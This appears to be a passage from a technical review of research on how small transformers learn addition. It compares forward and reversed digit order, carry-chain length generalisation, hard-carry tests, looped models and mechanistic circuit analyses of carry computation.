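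Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, give the clearest account of what can differ inside such runs, though for sorting rather than addition. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers until the loss was almost zero. When they then switched off the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly, while others failed completely. Only the models that needed both layers could sort much longer lists.

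The one-layer solution failed on lists of consecutive numbers, such as 41, 42 and 43 in some order, even when the lists were short. Numbers that close together are rare in a random list of 16, but a longer list drawn from the same range has smaller gaps, so an error that had hardly mattered in training became common. Gatmiry and colleagues could choose which solution emerged by changing the two layers' starting scales. With equal scales, 26% of 100 runs used both layers. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.010 to 0.013 increased this to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero.

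This is awkward for the RASP-Generalization Conjecture. Sorting has a short RASP-L program, yet most runs at equal scales learned something else, and the solution that used fewer layers failed. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solution generalised better, so simplicity did not consistently predict which solution would generalise. A defender could reply that the training lists were not diverse enough, since they seldom included close numbers. Addition with random digits could then have the same problem. The comparison is imperfect, because numbers are closer together in longer lists, whereas the chance of a carry chain at any one place is the same in longer sums.

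### Shortcuts to automata

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise theory of the difference between producing a correct answer and following a step-by-step procedure. The theory covers machines that read a sequence of inputs and, after each one, update their state, which is one of a fixed number. For T inputs, a transformer could copy such a machine by using one layer for each step. A shortcut produces the same states with so few layers that their number becomes negligible compared with T as T grows.

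A shortcut in this sense has to be right on every sequence of length T, which means it is not an approximation. But the definition allows a different network for each T, so a network can be a shortcut at 40 columns without being one at 41. Whether a shortcut is a length-independent procedure depends on how it works.

One kind exists for every such machine, and it generalises the method of combining column labels in pairs. The network works out how each input would change any state, then combines these effects group by group, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of T. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a version in which, after l layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ inputs, so six layers would cover 64 columns. A six-layer adder that relied only on this method would get every 40-digit sum right but miss a carry that had to travel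 through 70 columns. No realistic number of random sums would include such a carry.

A fixed number of layers is enough to simulate a large class of machines at every input length. Liu and colleagues use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks these machines down into simple counters and memory units, much as a whole number factorises into primes. A memory unit keeps its value until an input overwrites it. The carry is a memory unit with two values. A pair sum of 10 or more writes a 1, a pair sum of 8 or less writes a 0, and a 9 leaves the value unchanged. One attention layer can simulate a memory unit by finding the most recent input that wrote something. Once the pair sums are available, a head therefore only has to attend to the nearest lower column whose pair sum is not 9, however long the numbers are. In 381 + 619, for example, a head computing the carry into the thousands column would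 skip two 9s, find the 10 in the units column and output a carry.

A method that relies on counting is more brittle. To decide whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s, attention can count them, and neurons can then convert the total to "even" or "odd". Ordinary neurons have to learn that conversion separately for each total, so the method is exact for totals covered in training but unreliable for others.

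Even the memory unit may be hard to use on long inputs. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), a later paper from the same group, studies a one-bit memory task of this type. It proves that small transformers can represent the task, but reports that standard ones fail to extrapolate. Its proofs show that attention spread over many positions becomes diluted as the sequence grows, and that attention that must select one position may have too small a margin between that position's code and the others. A model could therefore use the right carry rule and still retrieve the wrong column's result in a long sum.

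Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on 19 machines with sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new sequences of that length. The models had seen at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they had not memorised the answers. The researchers do not claim that the models used the shortcuts in their proofs, though some attention patterns matched one of them.

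The transformers became less accurate when the inputs differed from their training data. On the even-or-odd task, the training sequences had about as many 1s as 0s, and accuracy fell on sequences with unusual numbers of 1s, as one would expect if the model had memorized which totals are even and which are odd. Accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences, both for this task and for tracking nested brackets. Shifting the positions at random during training helped but did not solve the problem. An LSTM kept perfect accuracy on all of these tests.

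Liu and colleagues conclude that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". The network computes a quantity other than the state, such as a total, and depends on training data that cover enough of that quantity's values. When they had the transformer write out intermediate states and favour recent tokens when attending, it learned a step-by-step solution that worked on longer sequences. Reversed addition resembles this remedy, so the theory of shortcuts casts more doubt on forward-order addition than on reversed addition.

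### Whether the carry is the part that fails

Variation between runs shows that some models miss the general rule, though the successful runs may have found it. But researchers chose the best run by its score on random sums, and that score barely distinguishes a rule that can carry across any number of columns from one that uses only five. The best run may therefore add well without having learned an exact rule.

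A short lookahead does not explain the failed runs well either. A long chain is just as likely at any given place in a 40-digit sum as in a 100-digit one, but longer sums have more places. A rule limited only by chain length that gets 99% of random 40-digit sums right should therefore get about 97.5% of 100-digit sums right. Two of the ten runs of Zhou, Alon and colleagues were almost perfect at 40 digits and close to zero at 100, which such a rule could not produce. In the experiment of Zhao and colleagues, a one-column rule would already fail on most 35-digit sums, which are shorter than the test sums. Something in the failed models must depend on the length of the numbers.

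The same reasoning weakens one explanation by Zhou, Alon and colleagues. In forward order, the performance of their models with FIRE declined beyond 60 digits, and they suggest that carry propagation had probably exceeded the models' capacity. But in random sums the longest carry chain grows only with the logarithm of the number length, so it is barely longer at 100 digits than at 60. Long chains alone are unlikely to cause a marked decline between those lengths.

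An obvious alternative is that the models may have trouble finding the digits to add, because longer numbers put more digits between a column's operands and its answer. As training length increased, the length of sums the models could handle grew out of proportion to the added digits, which also suggests this. The training sets for shorter numbers contained more sums, 120 million for up to 10 digits against 30 million for up to 40, so all four sets had between 615 and 660 million columns. The number of carries through three or more 9s was also fairly similar, at about 150,000 in the shortest set and 240,000 in the longest. Training on longer numbers therefore gave the models only slightly more practice at carrying, but far more at finding digits in long sums.

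The models trained on up to 20 and 30 digits generalized only to 25 and 45 digits, respectively. A rule that did not depend on length should not have such limits. These tests can't show whether the best model, trained on up to 40 digits, would fail soon after 100, because the format ran out of index hints at 102.

Lookup can also deteriorate for a more general reason. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, found that attention outputs vary less as a sequence grows, so longer inputs shift the values that later layers receive away from those seen in training. Rescaling the outputs improved performance on longer inputs in two lookup tasks, though it only partly removed this shift. They did not test addition in those experiments, but an adder that retrieves its operands through attention could have the same problem.

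## What the carry requires in forward and in reversed order

A model that finds the right two digits to add must still work out whether a carry arrives. How hard that is depends on which digits of the answer it has already written, so "the carry algorithm" is a different computation in each digit order. Zhou and colleagues wrote a RASP-L program for each order. Both programs first use index hints to match up the digits and add each pair, but they determine the carry differently. Both also require a 0 in front of each number, so that 381 + 619 becomes 0381 + 0619 and the last carry has a column to go to.

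The two programs show what each order requires, and they suggest that the two orders will lead to different mistakes. But the fact that a transformer could run a program doesn't prove that a trained one does.

### Reversed order: the last digit stores the carry

In reversed order, the model has just written the digit for one column and moves on to the column above. The program looks up three values: the pair sum of the column it has just answered, the digit it wrote there, and the pair sum of the next column. The next column receives a carry if

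- the last pair sum was more than 9, or
- the last pair sum was exactly 9 and the digit just written is 0.

The program adds any carry to the next pair sum and writes the last digit of the result.

The condition about the 0 is what takes a carry through a chain. A column with a pair sum of 9 can produce only a 9, if no carry came in, or a 0, if one did. A 0 therefore means that the total was 10 and that the column passed a carry on. On 381 + 619 the program runs like this:

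| Column | Pair sum | Last pair sum | Digit just written | Carry in? | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 | None | None | No | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | 0 | Yes, because 10 is more than 9 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 0 | Yes, because of the 9 and the 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 0 | Yes, because of the 9 and the 0 | 1 |

With 618 in place of 619, the units add to 9 and the program writes a 9. At the tens, the previous pair of digits sums to 9 and the digit written for it is 9, so the program adds no carry. The same happens at the hundreds and the thousands, and the answer is 0999.

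The hundreds and thousands go through the same test, and a chain of fifty 9s would only repeat it. Each step uses digits from at most one column down and requires no counting. A model with a fixed number of layers can follow a chain of any length this way, because it makes another pass through those layers for each new digit, and the written digit stores the carry between passes.

The earlier count of 200 cases per step assumed the incoming carry was known. Working out the carry as well raises the count only modestly, to 19 × 2 × 19 = 722 combinations. The previous pair sum has 19 possible values, each of which can produce two different digits, and the next pair sum also has 19 possible values. Even the rarest combination occurs about once in 20,000 columns of random digits.

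In reversed order, the model has to find the digits of two columns at each step instead of one. If it takes the previous pair sum from the wrong column, it can get the carry wrong even if it has learned the rule well. Reversed order therefore mostly shifts the difficulty of carrying to operand lookup rather than removing it.

The program also implies that a wrong digit should affect later digits only when its column has a pair sum of 9. Suppose the pair sum is 13 and the model writes 5 instead of 3 or 4. The next carry is still right, because the program takes it from the pair sum. But if the pair sum is 9, a carry came in, and the model writes anything other than 0, the carry is lost and every higher column in the chain is wrong. A researcher could test for this rule by altering the last written digit, much as Zhang and colleagues altered written states, and checking whether the model's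 next digit changes only when the last pair sum was 9.

Reversed order makes this easy rule available, but a model doesn't have to use it. The lower columns of the question are still in the input, and a model could compute the carry from a few of them instead of from its own output, as the bounded adders of the previous sections do. Only a test with long carry chains can show whether a model relies on a worse rule.

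### Forward order: finding where a carry comes to rest

In forward order, the model writes the leading digit before any lower digit of the answer. Zhou and colleagues' program starts with the columns that create carries, those whose two digits sum to 10 or more. For each of these, it finds the column where the carry stops, which is the nearest higher column whose two digits do not sum to 9.

RASP-L has no loops, so the program can't walk up the number one column at a time. It counts instead. From the leading column downwards, it keeps a running total of the columns whose pair sum is not 9. The total stays the same through a run of 9s and rises by one at every other column. A carry that starts where the total is 3 therefore comes to rest in the first column where the total was 2. The sum 52,381 + 17,619 has a carry of this kind:

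| | Leading 0 | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair sum | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Digit written | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The carry starts in the units, where the total is 3. The first column with a total of 2 is the ten-thousands, so the 6 there becomes a 7.

Inside the chain, the program uses the digits it has already written instead of the count. The ten-thousands column had a pair sum of 6 but its output digit is 7, so it must have received a carry from the column below. That column has a pair sum of 9, so it could pass on a carry only if it received one. Its digit is therefore 0, and by the same reasoning so is the digit of the next column down, which also has a pair sum of 9.

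Only one digit in each carry chain needs information from the far end, but the other digits depend on that one. If a model wrongly wrote 6 instead of 7 for the ten-thousands digit and then followed the rule correctly, the 6 would imply that no carry had come up. The model would then write 9, 9, 9 and 0, giving 69,990 instead of 70,000.

The count has to be exact, because an error of one puts the carry in the wrong column, and exact counting gets harder as numbers grow. A random 40-digit sum has about 36 columns whose pair sum is not 9, while a random 100-digit sum has about 90. Longer sums therefore produce counts that never appeared in training, which is also why counting is unreliable for parity.

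One difficulty is that attention computes averages. If a head attends equally to ten columns and seven of them count toward the total, it returns 0.7, and an eighth would raise this to 0.8. With 100 columns, one more changes the average by only 0.01. Later layers have to recover the total from this average, so they must magnify a difference that shrinks as the numbers get longer, using weights learned on shorter numbers. Zhou and colleagues note that an existing construction for this kind of count in a transformer needs weights that grow in proportion to sequence length.

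But forward addition may not need a count. RASP-L also lets attention return the smallest of the values it selects, and the one-line sorting program uses this to find the next number in order. The same operation could apparently find the nearest lower column whose pair sum is not 9. The program would then only have to check whether that sum is 10 or more. This is the lookup that treats the carry as a memory unit, and it would make the forward program only a few lines longer than the reversed one.

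If that is right, the two printed programs exaggerate the difference between the orders. Zhou and colleagues use the much greater length of the forward program to explain why forward addition is harder to learn, but their conjecture concerns the length of the shortest program. Their models did learn reversed addition faster, with training sums of up to 45 digits. This result fits a difference in difficulty but does not depend on the forward program being so long.

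### Getting a carry through a long chain

The programs use two ways of getting a carry through a run of 9s. A network could also move the carry up by one column in each layer. The three methods need different things as the chain gets longer:

| Method | What has to grow with the chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One step per written digit | The number of written digits, which grows anyway | The reversed-order program |
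| One lookup across the whole number | The precision of the counting or attention | The forward-order program |
| One column per layer or loop | The number of layers or loops | The parallel carry algorithm |

The parallel carry algorithm comes from Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*. It first adds the digits in every column. Then, in each round, every column that has reached 10 keeps its last digit and passes 1 to the column above, all at the same time, and the rounds go on until no column holds 10 or more. For 381 + 619 this takes three rounds:

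| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair sums | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Read literally, the printed pseudocode would lose a carry that turns a 9 into a 10. The illustration beside it, in which a carry cascades through three stages, shows what the researchers meant.)

Each 9 in a chain adds a round. If each round takes at least one layer, and adding the digits takes another, a six-layer transformer can do at most five rounds, so it can't pass a carry through more than four 9s. A model that carried this way would have learned a bounded approximation, even if it performed every round correctly.

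Sabbaghi and colleagues tested six-layer models that produce all the digits of the answer at once. Neither digit order applies to such a model. For every column it is in the position of a forward-order model writing its first digit, with no earlier output to read. They trained on 100,000 random sums of up to five digits and tested on up to 50. With an encoding based on the relative positions of digits, the models could add much longer numbers than they had trained on, though accuracy declined gradually with length. (The researchers used a small set of longer sums to choose the best moment in training, which probably flatters the results somewhat.)

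Accuracy fell significantly as carries had to travel through more 9s, but it hardly fell on sums with many independent carries in neighbouring columns. This shows that having many carries did not cause the errors.

These models may have struggled with long chains for several reasons. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that relative encoding leads a model to memorise a fixed set of lower columns to check for each column, reaching only as far down as the training sums required. Such a model could handle numbers of any length, but only if their carry chains stayed within that range. The number of layers would limit chains to the same length, since in a five-digit sum the longest chain that starts with a carry has four 9s. Chains that long were also rare in the training data, occurring in only about four or five of every 100,000 random sums by simple counting.

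In a further experiment, the researchers trained models either on sums chosen so that every chain length was equally common or on an even mixture of those and random sums. These training sets had roughly 16,000 and 8,000 examples of the longest chain, respectively. On 40-digit test sums, both kinds of model kept more of their accuracy on long chains than models trained only on random sums, including on chains longer than any in training. The mixture did best at most chain lengths. All the models had six layers, so depth can't have been the only thing limiting those trained on random sums.

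Depth can also grow with the input in a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly and can do so more times for longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a program that adds two n-digit binary numbers in n + 1 loops. Each loop adds every column without carrying, records which columns produced a carry, and shifts the carries up one place relative to the sum. This is the parallel carry algorithm in binary, where a pair sum of 1 passes on an incoming carry, as a pair sum of 9 does in decimal.

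In one study, researchers trained looped models on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, in forward order and without index hints or position encodings. The repeated block had three layers, and the number of loops matched the number of digits. The training data contained only questions and final answers, with no examples of what each loop should do. But a ten-digit sum had to be right after ten loops and an eleven-digit sum after eleven, which encourages the block to learn a step it can repeat.

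The looped models were still almost perfect on numbers ten digits longer than those in training, while ordinary models with twenty times as many layers as the block failed. This supports the idea that depth should grow with the input. A model with the same looped block but a fixed number of loops did better than the ordinary model but worse than the one whose loops increased with the input. During testing, the researchers supplied the right number of loops. Stopping at the loop where the model was most confident also worked for addition, partly because the answer stayed the same for several loops after the model reached it.

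But these tests show little about unusually long chains. Chains are much more common in binary than in decimal, so six million training sums of up to 19 digits probably included carries through as many as 17 columns. By simple counting, the 6,400 random test sums at 29 digits probably included no carry longer than that. Fan and colleagues showed that their models can repeat a learned step for longer numbers, but a hard-carry test would have better shown whether the carry itself can continue through more loops than it did in training.

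A carry's movement up a number is easier to see in the adder in *NCPU*, the network that applies one local rule in every cell of a grid. In the binary sum 127 + 1, the carry passes through seven bits, and the researchers saw a wave of activity climb the grid over about 30 steps. Across three models, each extra bit the carry had to pass through delayed the correct output by about 3.5 steps.

They also switched off one of the 16 values that each cell stores. One eight-bit model still got 90% of the sums without a carry right, but only 18% of those with a carry chain of three or more bits. In another, the figures were 90% and 0%. Only ten of the eight-bit test sums had no carry, so 90% is nine sums, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the value has a special role in carrying.

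The adders in the previous section extended well to eight bits only after training on at least three, the shortest width at which a carry can pass through a middle position. The researchers suggest that training on this step made the difference, but they did not test this directly. They also measured accuracy per bit, which is more lenient than exact match. With 98% of bits correct, only about 83% of eight-bit sums might be entirely correct.

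Even with the same rule in every cell, the adder gives reliable answers only for about as many steps as it ran in training, which was at most 128. Three of the four models tested for longer had lost most of their answers by step 256. At 3.5 steps per bit, a carry could cross about 34 bits in 128 steps. The rule for passing a carry on doesn't depend on the length of the number, but the adder needs enough steps to apply it, just as a transformer that carries one column per layer needs enough layers.

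### The hard-carry experiment

The most direct comparison of the two orders is Zhou and colleagues' 50-digit hard-carry tests. After training on random sums, no forward-order run extrapolated to these tests. In reversed order, most of the 20 runs at each training length above 40 digits had perfect scores.

The test extrapolates by fewer than ten columns, from just over 40 digits to 50, so it doesn't measure how the same models would do at 100 or 1,000 digits. Extrapolation was worse with rotary position encodings than with learned ones. The carry rule is the same under either encoding, so the difference more likely comes from trouble handling positions than from trouble carrying.

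The test is much harder when measured by the length of the carry chain. Training used roughly a billion tokens, which by simple counting contain about 80 million columns where both numbers had a random digit. The longest carry in that data probably travels through seven or eight 9s, while the carry in a 50-digit hard-carry sum travels through 49. The reversed-order models therefore handled chains about six times as long as any they were likely to have seen in training, which is good evidence that they did not rely on a fixed number of lower columns.

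Poor counting does not explain the failure in forward order. In a hard-carry sum, the forward program's running total is 1 at the leading 0, stays at 1 through all the 9s, and reaches 2 at the units. In a random 50-digit sum, it reaches about 46. A model that ran the printed program but counted unreliably should therefore do at least as well on hard-carry sums as on random ones. Yet the forward-order models did well on random sums and failed only on hard-carry ones, as a model that looked only a few digits ahead would.

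However, a hard-carry test can miss one kind of short lookahead. If all its sums resemble 381 + 619, a carry arrives in every column above the units. The hypothetical adder with a lookahead of two gets these sums wrong because it assumes that no carry arrives when both pair sums it inspects are 9. If it assumed instead that a carry does arrive, it would get every one of them right without following a chain to its end.

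Guessing whether a carry arrives is unlikely to account for the reversed-order result. In random training sums, a run of 9s is about as likely to receive a carry as not, except that a run reaching down to the units never receives one. If training favours either guess, it therefore favours "no carry". That guess could explain why all the forward-order models failed, but reversed-order models that relied on it should have failed too.

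The problem is more serious for balanced carry sampling, the training method that made chains of every length equally common. Zhou and colleagues placed each chain at random within the first number, then chose the second number to produce it. After this training, the typical run did well on both random and hard-carry sums at 50 digits, in both orders.

Long chains in training may have taught the forward-order models a better rule, but they could also have taught them a shortcut. If a carry travelled through all of these chains, as it does in 381 + 619, then almost every long run of 9s in training came with a carry. "After several 9s, assume that a carry arrives" would then be a nearly perfect rule for the training sums. A model using this rule would also pass both tests, because long runs of 9s are rare in random sums and the guess is correct on the hard-carry sums.

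The improvement that Sabbaghi and colleagues found on long chains is open to the same doubt, since their measure counts only runs of 9s that a carry sets off. In both cases, researchers could resolve this doubt by pairing each hard-carry sum with one that has the same 9s but no carry. For example, 381 + 619 carries through the tens and hundreds, while 381 + 618 has the same 9s in those places but no carry. A model that follows the chain would get both sums right, and a model that guesses would get only one.

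## Carry circuits in small models trained on arithmetic

Pairs of sums with the same 9s can show whether a model follows a carry chain to its end, but not how. To find out how, researchers have trained small transformers only on arithmetic and examined their parts. These experiments give good evidence that a transformer can compute carries internally, but nearly all of them use numbers of the same length as those in training.

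### How far one layer can look

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) used 1.8 million sums to train a one-layer model with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers in forward order.

The three heads work on neighbouring columns. When the model predicts the thousands digit, for example, one head attends to the pair of thousands digits, another to the hundreds and the third to the tens. For the next answer digit, all three move one column to the right. According to Quirke and Barez, the thousands head supplies the last digit of its pair's sum, which has ten possible values. The hundreds head indicates whether its pair produces a carry, sums to 9, or does neither. The tens head indicates only whether its pair produces a carry. The neurons then have to map only 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations to the correct answer digit.

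To test this account, Quirke and Barez replaced the model's internal state at each token position with its average. Positions before the equals sign did not matter, and each later position mainly affected the answer digit the model was about to write. The researchers also replaced the output of one head at a time. On sums without carries, doing this to the head that reads the answer digit's own column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing it to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. The evidence that the model works column by column is therefore fairly strong. The evidence that the other two heads handle carrying rests more on where they attend, and Quirke and Barez say they have not tested their account of the neurons.

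An adder like this has a lookahead of two. It can add 45 and 55, where the carry passes through one column whose digits sum to 9, but not 445 and 555, where it passes through two. The training data contained extra sums with long carry chains, so a lack of such examples doesn't explain the failure.

The model answered 0901 to 555 + 446, which suggests that it passes carries across even fewer columns. Quirke and Barez's pseudocode would take the carry one column further and answer 0001. The measured error rate fits the pseudocode better. When Quirke and colleagues retrained the one-layer model for their later paper, it got 1.26% of a million test sums wrong. If those sums were random, the calculated error rate would be 1.35% for a model that looks two columns back, as the pseudocode does, and about 17% for one that looks back only one.

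Quirke and Barez also trained separate models on 10-digit and 15-digit sums. The heads still covered three columns at a time, so the reach of the carry did not grow with the length of the numbers. The rule itself isn't limited to five or fifteen columns, and a model might apply it to longer numbers if it could find the digits. It would still be a bounded approximation, because two 9s in a row would stop a carry. Quirke and Barez did not test any model on sums longer than those it had trained on.

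It is less clear how to make these models handle longer carry chains. Quirke and colleagues tried training a one-layer model on more long chains and giving it four or five heads instead of three, but neither change reduced its loss. The smallest model that did much better had two layers with three heads each. Extra heads helped more in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), where one-layer adders scored 98.7% with two heads, 99.9% with three and 100% with four, on 10,000 random sums.

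On five-digit sums, looking ahead two columns would give 98.65% accuracy and looking ahead three would give 99.91%, so the extra heads may simply have let the model use more columns. The one-head model doesn't fit this pattern, since it scored 89.1% and looking ahead one column would give about 83%. The perfect score is weak evidence of anything beyond a limited lookahead, because looking ahead four columns would get only about one random five-digit sum in 22,000 wrong.

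### A carry with three values

Small models with two or three layers can do much better. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small models, including the one-layer model, on addition, subtraction or both. Twenty-nine of them, including 13 of the 16 trained only on addition, made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. The largest of those 13 handled 13-digit numbers.

The researchers believe that these models use their three-label method, in which U marks a column whose pair sum is 9. The method suits forward order because a model can start before reading the whole question. In 555 + 448, it can label the hundreds and tens U right after reading the two 4s. The 8 then determines the carry, so by the equals sign the model can compute that the answer starts with a 1.

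Each later digit needs the last digit of its pair sum and the resolved carry, which is the carry that actually arrives once every U below has become a 0 or a 1:

| Column | Pair sum | Label | Last digit of pair sum | Resolved carry in | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | None | None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | U | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | U | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 13 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

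The training data probably helped. The researchers devoted 60% of it to rare cases, which for addition they made by changing some digits of one number so that those columns summed to 9. A run of these columns receives a carry only if the column to its right produces one, which happens about half the time. The models therefore could not learn the shortcut of adding a carry whenever several columns in a row sum to 9, which may have been available with balanced carry sampling.

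The error rates alone don't show that the models can follow carry chains as long as their numbers allow. If the million test sums were random, a 13-digit adder that looked only six digits ahead would make about three errors, and the trained 13-digit model made one. Quirke and colleagues give better evidence, reporting that their models solve sums such as a ten-digit one in which a carry passes through nine 9s.

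The researchers then ran an automated search for the parts that the method requires. A candidate had to attend to the right digits, at a position where the necessary digits were already available, and come after any part whose result it used. They also switched off each candidate to see whether the expected errors appeared. In all 27 accurate models that could add, including those that could also subtract, the search found the same three kinds of parts: those that add a pair of digits without carrying, those that label a column, and those that resolve the carry. The heads that performed each function varied from model to model.

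A search for a particular method may find it by chance if a model has enough parts. The researchers therefore checked whether the parts they had found could add without the rest. They treated each head or layer of neurons at each token position as a separate node, which gives 152 nodes in a five-digit model with two layers. They kept 48 of these and replaced each remaining node's output with its average. The model retained 94% of its original accuracy, compared with none when they kept a random set of 48 nodes instead.

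This is strong evidence that the 48 nodes perform most of the computation, though it comes from a single five-digit model. A harsher version of the test gave the discarded nodes values from other sums instead of averages, and the model kept only 62% of its accuracy. Wrong information from those nodes evidently hurts accuracy more than missing information does.

The same test showed that, in models that both add and subtract, the nodes on the map were not enough for subtraction. The ablation search had missed heads that delivered the borrow, because other heads could take over when any one of them was off. Restoring about ten of the missing heads brought accuracy back to at least 94%. A circuit map built by removing one part at a time may therefore be incomplete even when the model does use every part on it.

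### Patching the resolved carry

The most important test concerns the resolved carry, because a model could label every column correctly and still fail to pass a carry through a run of 9s. Quirke and colleagues used activation patching on four models, with six-digit and eight-digit numbers. They swapped internal values between sums so that only the carry deciding a digit changed. That digit changed as predicted, but it stayed the same in control swaps that did not alter the deciding carry. Several heads delivered the carry, so no single node was necessary.

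They also moved the carry signal gradually from its "no carry" value to its "carry" value. In addition models of five sizes, from 5 to 13 digits, the answer digit switched at a threshold rather than passing through intermediate states. One would expect a threshold if the signal acts as a single bit, and it may also help a model tolerate small errors in the signal.

The evidence for the third value, U, is less direct. In the five-digit model, the outputs of some heads form three clusters, one for each label. But in the patching experiments, each column's own carry behaved as a binary value that depended only on whether the pair sum reached 10. A binary value can't distinguish a pair sum of 9 from one of 8, so the model must also use information about 9s to resolve a chain. The clusters show that this information is present, but they don't show that the model combines labels exactly as the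 written method does.

Quirke and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. They show that the correct carry arrives and changes the digit, but not that any single head picks out the column that determines the carry. That selection is crucial for long carry chains because a head that always finds the deciding column could work at any length, while a set of heads that each check a fixed column could not.

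A second gap is in timing. In the written method, the model resolves every carry by the equals sign. In the trained models, probes could read the resolved carry only after a delay of two tokens for five-digit and six-digit numbers and three tokens for eight-digit numbers. With so few sizes, it is hard to tell whether the delay would keep growing with longer numbers or ever cause errors.

The carry signal also becomes harder to read in larger models. At 10 to 13 digits, the internal states for "carry" and "no carry" lie closer together, and the researchers could not establish where the carry came from. They suggest that the model uses the same method but represents more columns within the same range of values. If so, numerical precision would eventually limit the length of the numbers it can add. However, each size is a separately trained model, so the trend does not show how one model would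 handle longer inputs.

A five-digit model needs the same carry information for several answer digits and has an accurate value available early. Patching showed that for one middle digit, the model instead recomputes a carry from nearby digits and uses the earlier value only where the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues think that the model first learned this simple calculation, which is enough for about 90% accuracy, and later learned to correct it. The model gets five-digit sums right, but its method looks more like a short rule with a correction than the written method, which repeats one rule from column to column.

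### Whether such a circuit could handle another column

The strongest reason to doubt that these circuits are length-independent is that they depend on position. In one six-digit model, the heads label the columns in an irregular order. They label the hundreds and tens columns when the model reads the tens digit of the second number, the thousands column at the units digit, the units column and, redundantly, the tens again at the equals sign, and the two highest columns at the plus sign that begins the answer. A model that labelled the columns one after another would show a more regular pattern.

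A head that attended to the same token positions in a seven-digit sum as in a six-digit sum would add digits from different columns. In a six-digit sum, the thousands digits of the two numbers are the third and tenth tokens. In a seven-digit sum, the third token is the first number's ten-thousands digit, and the tenth is the second number's hundred-thousands digit. Counting back from the end of the question wouldn't solve the problem, because the extra digit also increases the distance between their matching digits.

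The part of the circuit that produces the answer is more regular. At each answer token, two heads read the pair of digits for the next answer digit, moving one column to the right each time. This looks like a step a model could repeat for longer numbers if it could match their columns.

The circuit maps do not establish that a model uses one rule for combining labels at every position, because different heads do the same job at different positions. It is still possible, as a defender of the procedure view could argue, that position affects only operand lookup. The weights are the same at every position, so a model might use position only to decide which labels to combine and then apply the same rule everywhere. Index hints could then allow that rule to work on longer numbers.

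Training repeatedly produces a similar method for 5, 8 or 13 digits, with new weights each time. This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues call a non-uniform solution, so the similarity is not evidence of a length-independent procedure. Quirke and colleagues report no test of any model on numbers longer than those it trained on.

### Adding in one layer and carrying in the next

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) examined how a model handled longer numbers than it was trained on. He first studied two-layer models that added three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. Like the models of Sabbaghi and colleagues, they produced all the answer digits at once. All six training runs reached perfect accuracy.

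In the models' first layer, attention combined the two digits in each column. The internal states then separated columns whose digits summed to 10 or more from those whose digits did not, with sums of 9 as a special case. In the second layer, one head, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, used information from the next lower place to help determine whether a carry was needed. The last layer of neurons then added the carried 1.

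Kruthoff switched off the decision head and the final neurons in turn to check these roles. The results differed sharply according to whether a digit needed a carry:

| Part switched off | Digits that need a carry | Hundreds and tens digits that need no carry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision head | All right | 31–58% right, the rest one too high |
| Final neurons | 0–14% right, nearly all the rest one too low | 89–99% right |

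The errors are almost always off by one. Without the decision head, a model often added an unnecessary carry. Without the final neurons, it usually left out the carry but still added the digits correctly. In one model, Kruthoff removed about 86 of the 128 neurons, which stopped all carrying but didn't affect any sum that needed no carry.

He found much the same arrangement in three-layer models, in models that add four-digit numbers and in models that write one digit at a time. His one-layer models never separated sums by whether a carry was needed, and none learned to add perfectly. This fits the failure of Quirke and Barez's one-layer model, which also needed information from one column to affect how it handled another.

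Other trained models may not show such a clear division, even when they add correctly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two transformers that add two-digit numbers correctly. In the one trained to use few attention links, the first layer attends to the digits to be added, and the second attends to the carry only when it is needed. The ordinary one spreads its attention widely and shows no such pattern.

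The three-digit task also tests only short carry chains. Because the totals stay below 1,000, a carry can pass through at most one column whose digits sum to 9, the tens column. A model with a lookahead of two would therefore never make a mistake. Four-digit sums allow one more such column. Kruthoff shows convincingly that his models carry at these lengths, but the circuit he describes could be either a length-independent procedure or a bounded approximation. He notes that "algorithm" is not strictly accurate, because the models can't add longer numbers without further training.

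### From three digits to six

To test longer numbers, Kruthoff trained new models with room for six digits. The training sums still had three digits, padded with zeros on the left. These models reached only 10–15% accuracy on six-digit sums.

One model did better for a while, getting about 20% of six-digit sums right after 500 passes through the training data, but only 2% after 1,000. Kruthoff found that at the halfway point, attention already matched the digits in all six columns, and an attention head was also bringing in information from the column below. As training continued, the attention patterns for the three unfamiliar columns deteriorated.

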